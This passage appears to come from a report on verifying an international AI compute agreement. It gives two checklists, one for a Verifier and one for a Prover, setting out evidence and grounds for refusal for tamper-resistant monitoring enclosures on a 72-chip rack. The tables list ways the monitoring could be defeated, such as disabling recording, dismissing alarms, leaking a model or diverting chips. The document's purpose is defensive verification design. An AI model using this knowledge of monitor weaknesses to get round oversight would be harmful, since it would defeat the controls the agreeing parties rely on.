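Each side should make its own decision, because an enclosure can be good enough for one and unacceptable to the other. Acceptance should cover only a particular design and firmware version, and it should expire after a set time. A new attack on a similar device should trigger a new test. The figures in the tables come from the specification for the 72-chip rack, and another agreement would need its own figures.

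**For the Verifier**

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Does a break-in take longer than the time between inspections? | Timed attacks on fresh units by its own team and outside teams | Any team got in unnoticed within the agreed time |
| Do the gateway, sensors and signing processor match the design? | Its own tests on units that both sides picked at random | The Prover chose the units or handled them alone |
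| Does the rack run the agreed monitoring code? | A binary that it built itself, with a hash that matches the device's report | The hashes differ, or the report leaves out a setting that can turn off recording |
| Does all traffic pass through the gateway? | Leak tests with a transmitter and a hidden file inside the shell | The whole site could leak a forbidden model before anyone noticed |
| Could someone else sign the reports? | A key created in its presence, partly from its own random number | Anyone holds a copy of the key |
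| Will somebody investigate alarms? | Results of staged break-ins, and the rules for closing a case | The Prover can dismiss an alarm or lower the sensitivity alone |
| Do the checks fail independently? | A list of the parts, power supplies and staff that they share | One action can fool all of them |
| Could the Prover do the work elsewhere? | Chip sales records, inspections and its own intelligence | The missing chips would be enough for the forbidden work |

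**For the Prover**

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Does only agreed information reach the Verifier? | A copy of every outgoing message, which it can recompute | The Verifier's equipment sends anything the Prover cannot explain |
| Can the Verifier's tests reveal secrets? | Limits on the questions and results, and a way to screen the tests | The Verifier can ask any question it likes |
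| Can anyone sabotage the rack through the enclosure? | The full design and code, and a search by its own red team | Somebody can install an update or stop the rack without its consent |
| What will false alarms cost? | Months of operation without tampering, on racks with real chips | A false alarm can destroy chips, or the expected interruptions exceed the budget |
| Can it prove that it left the enclosure alone? | Seals, recordings and logs that both sides accept | An ordinary fault would look the same as cheating |
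| What will inspectors see? | Fixed routes, limits on challenge visits and rules for repairs | The Verifier can use an alarm to visit unrelated sites |
| Is the burden affordable? | Measured costs and lost computing time from a trial | The total exceeds 5%, or 20% if both governments have given the agreement their highest backing |
| Does the rival accept the same checks? | Equivalent enclosures and inspections on the rival's hardware | The rival exempts hardware that could do the forbidden work |
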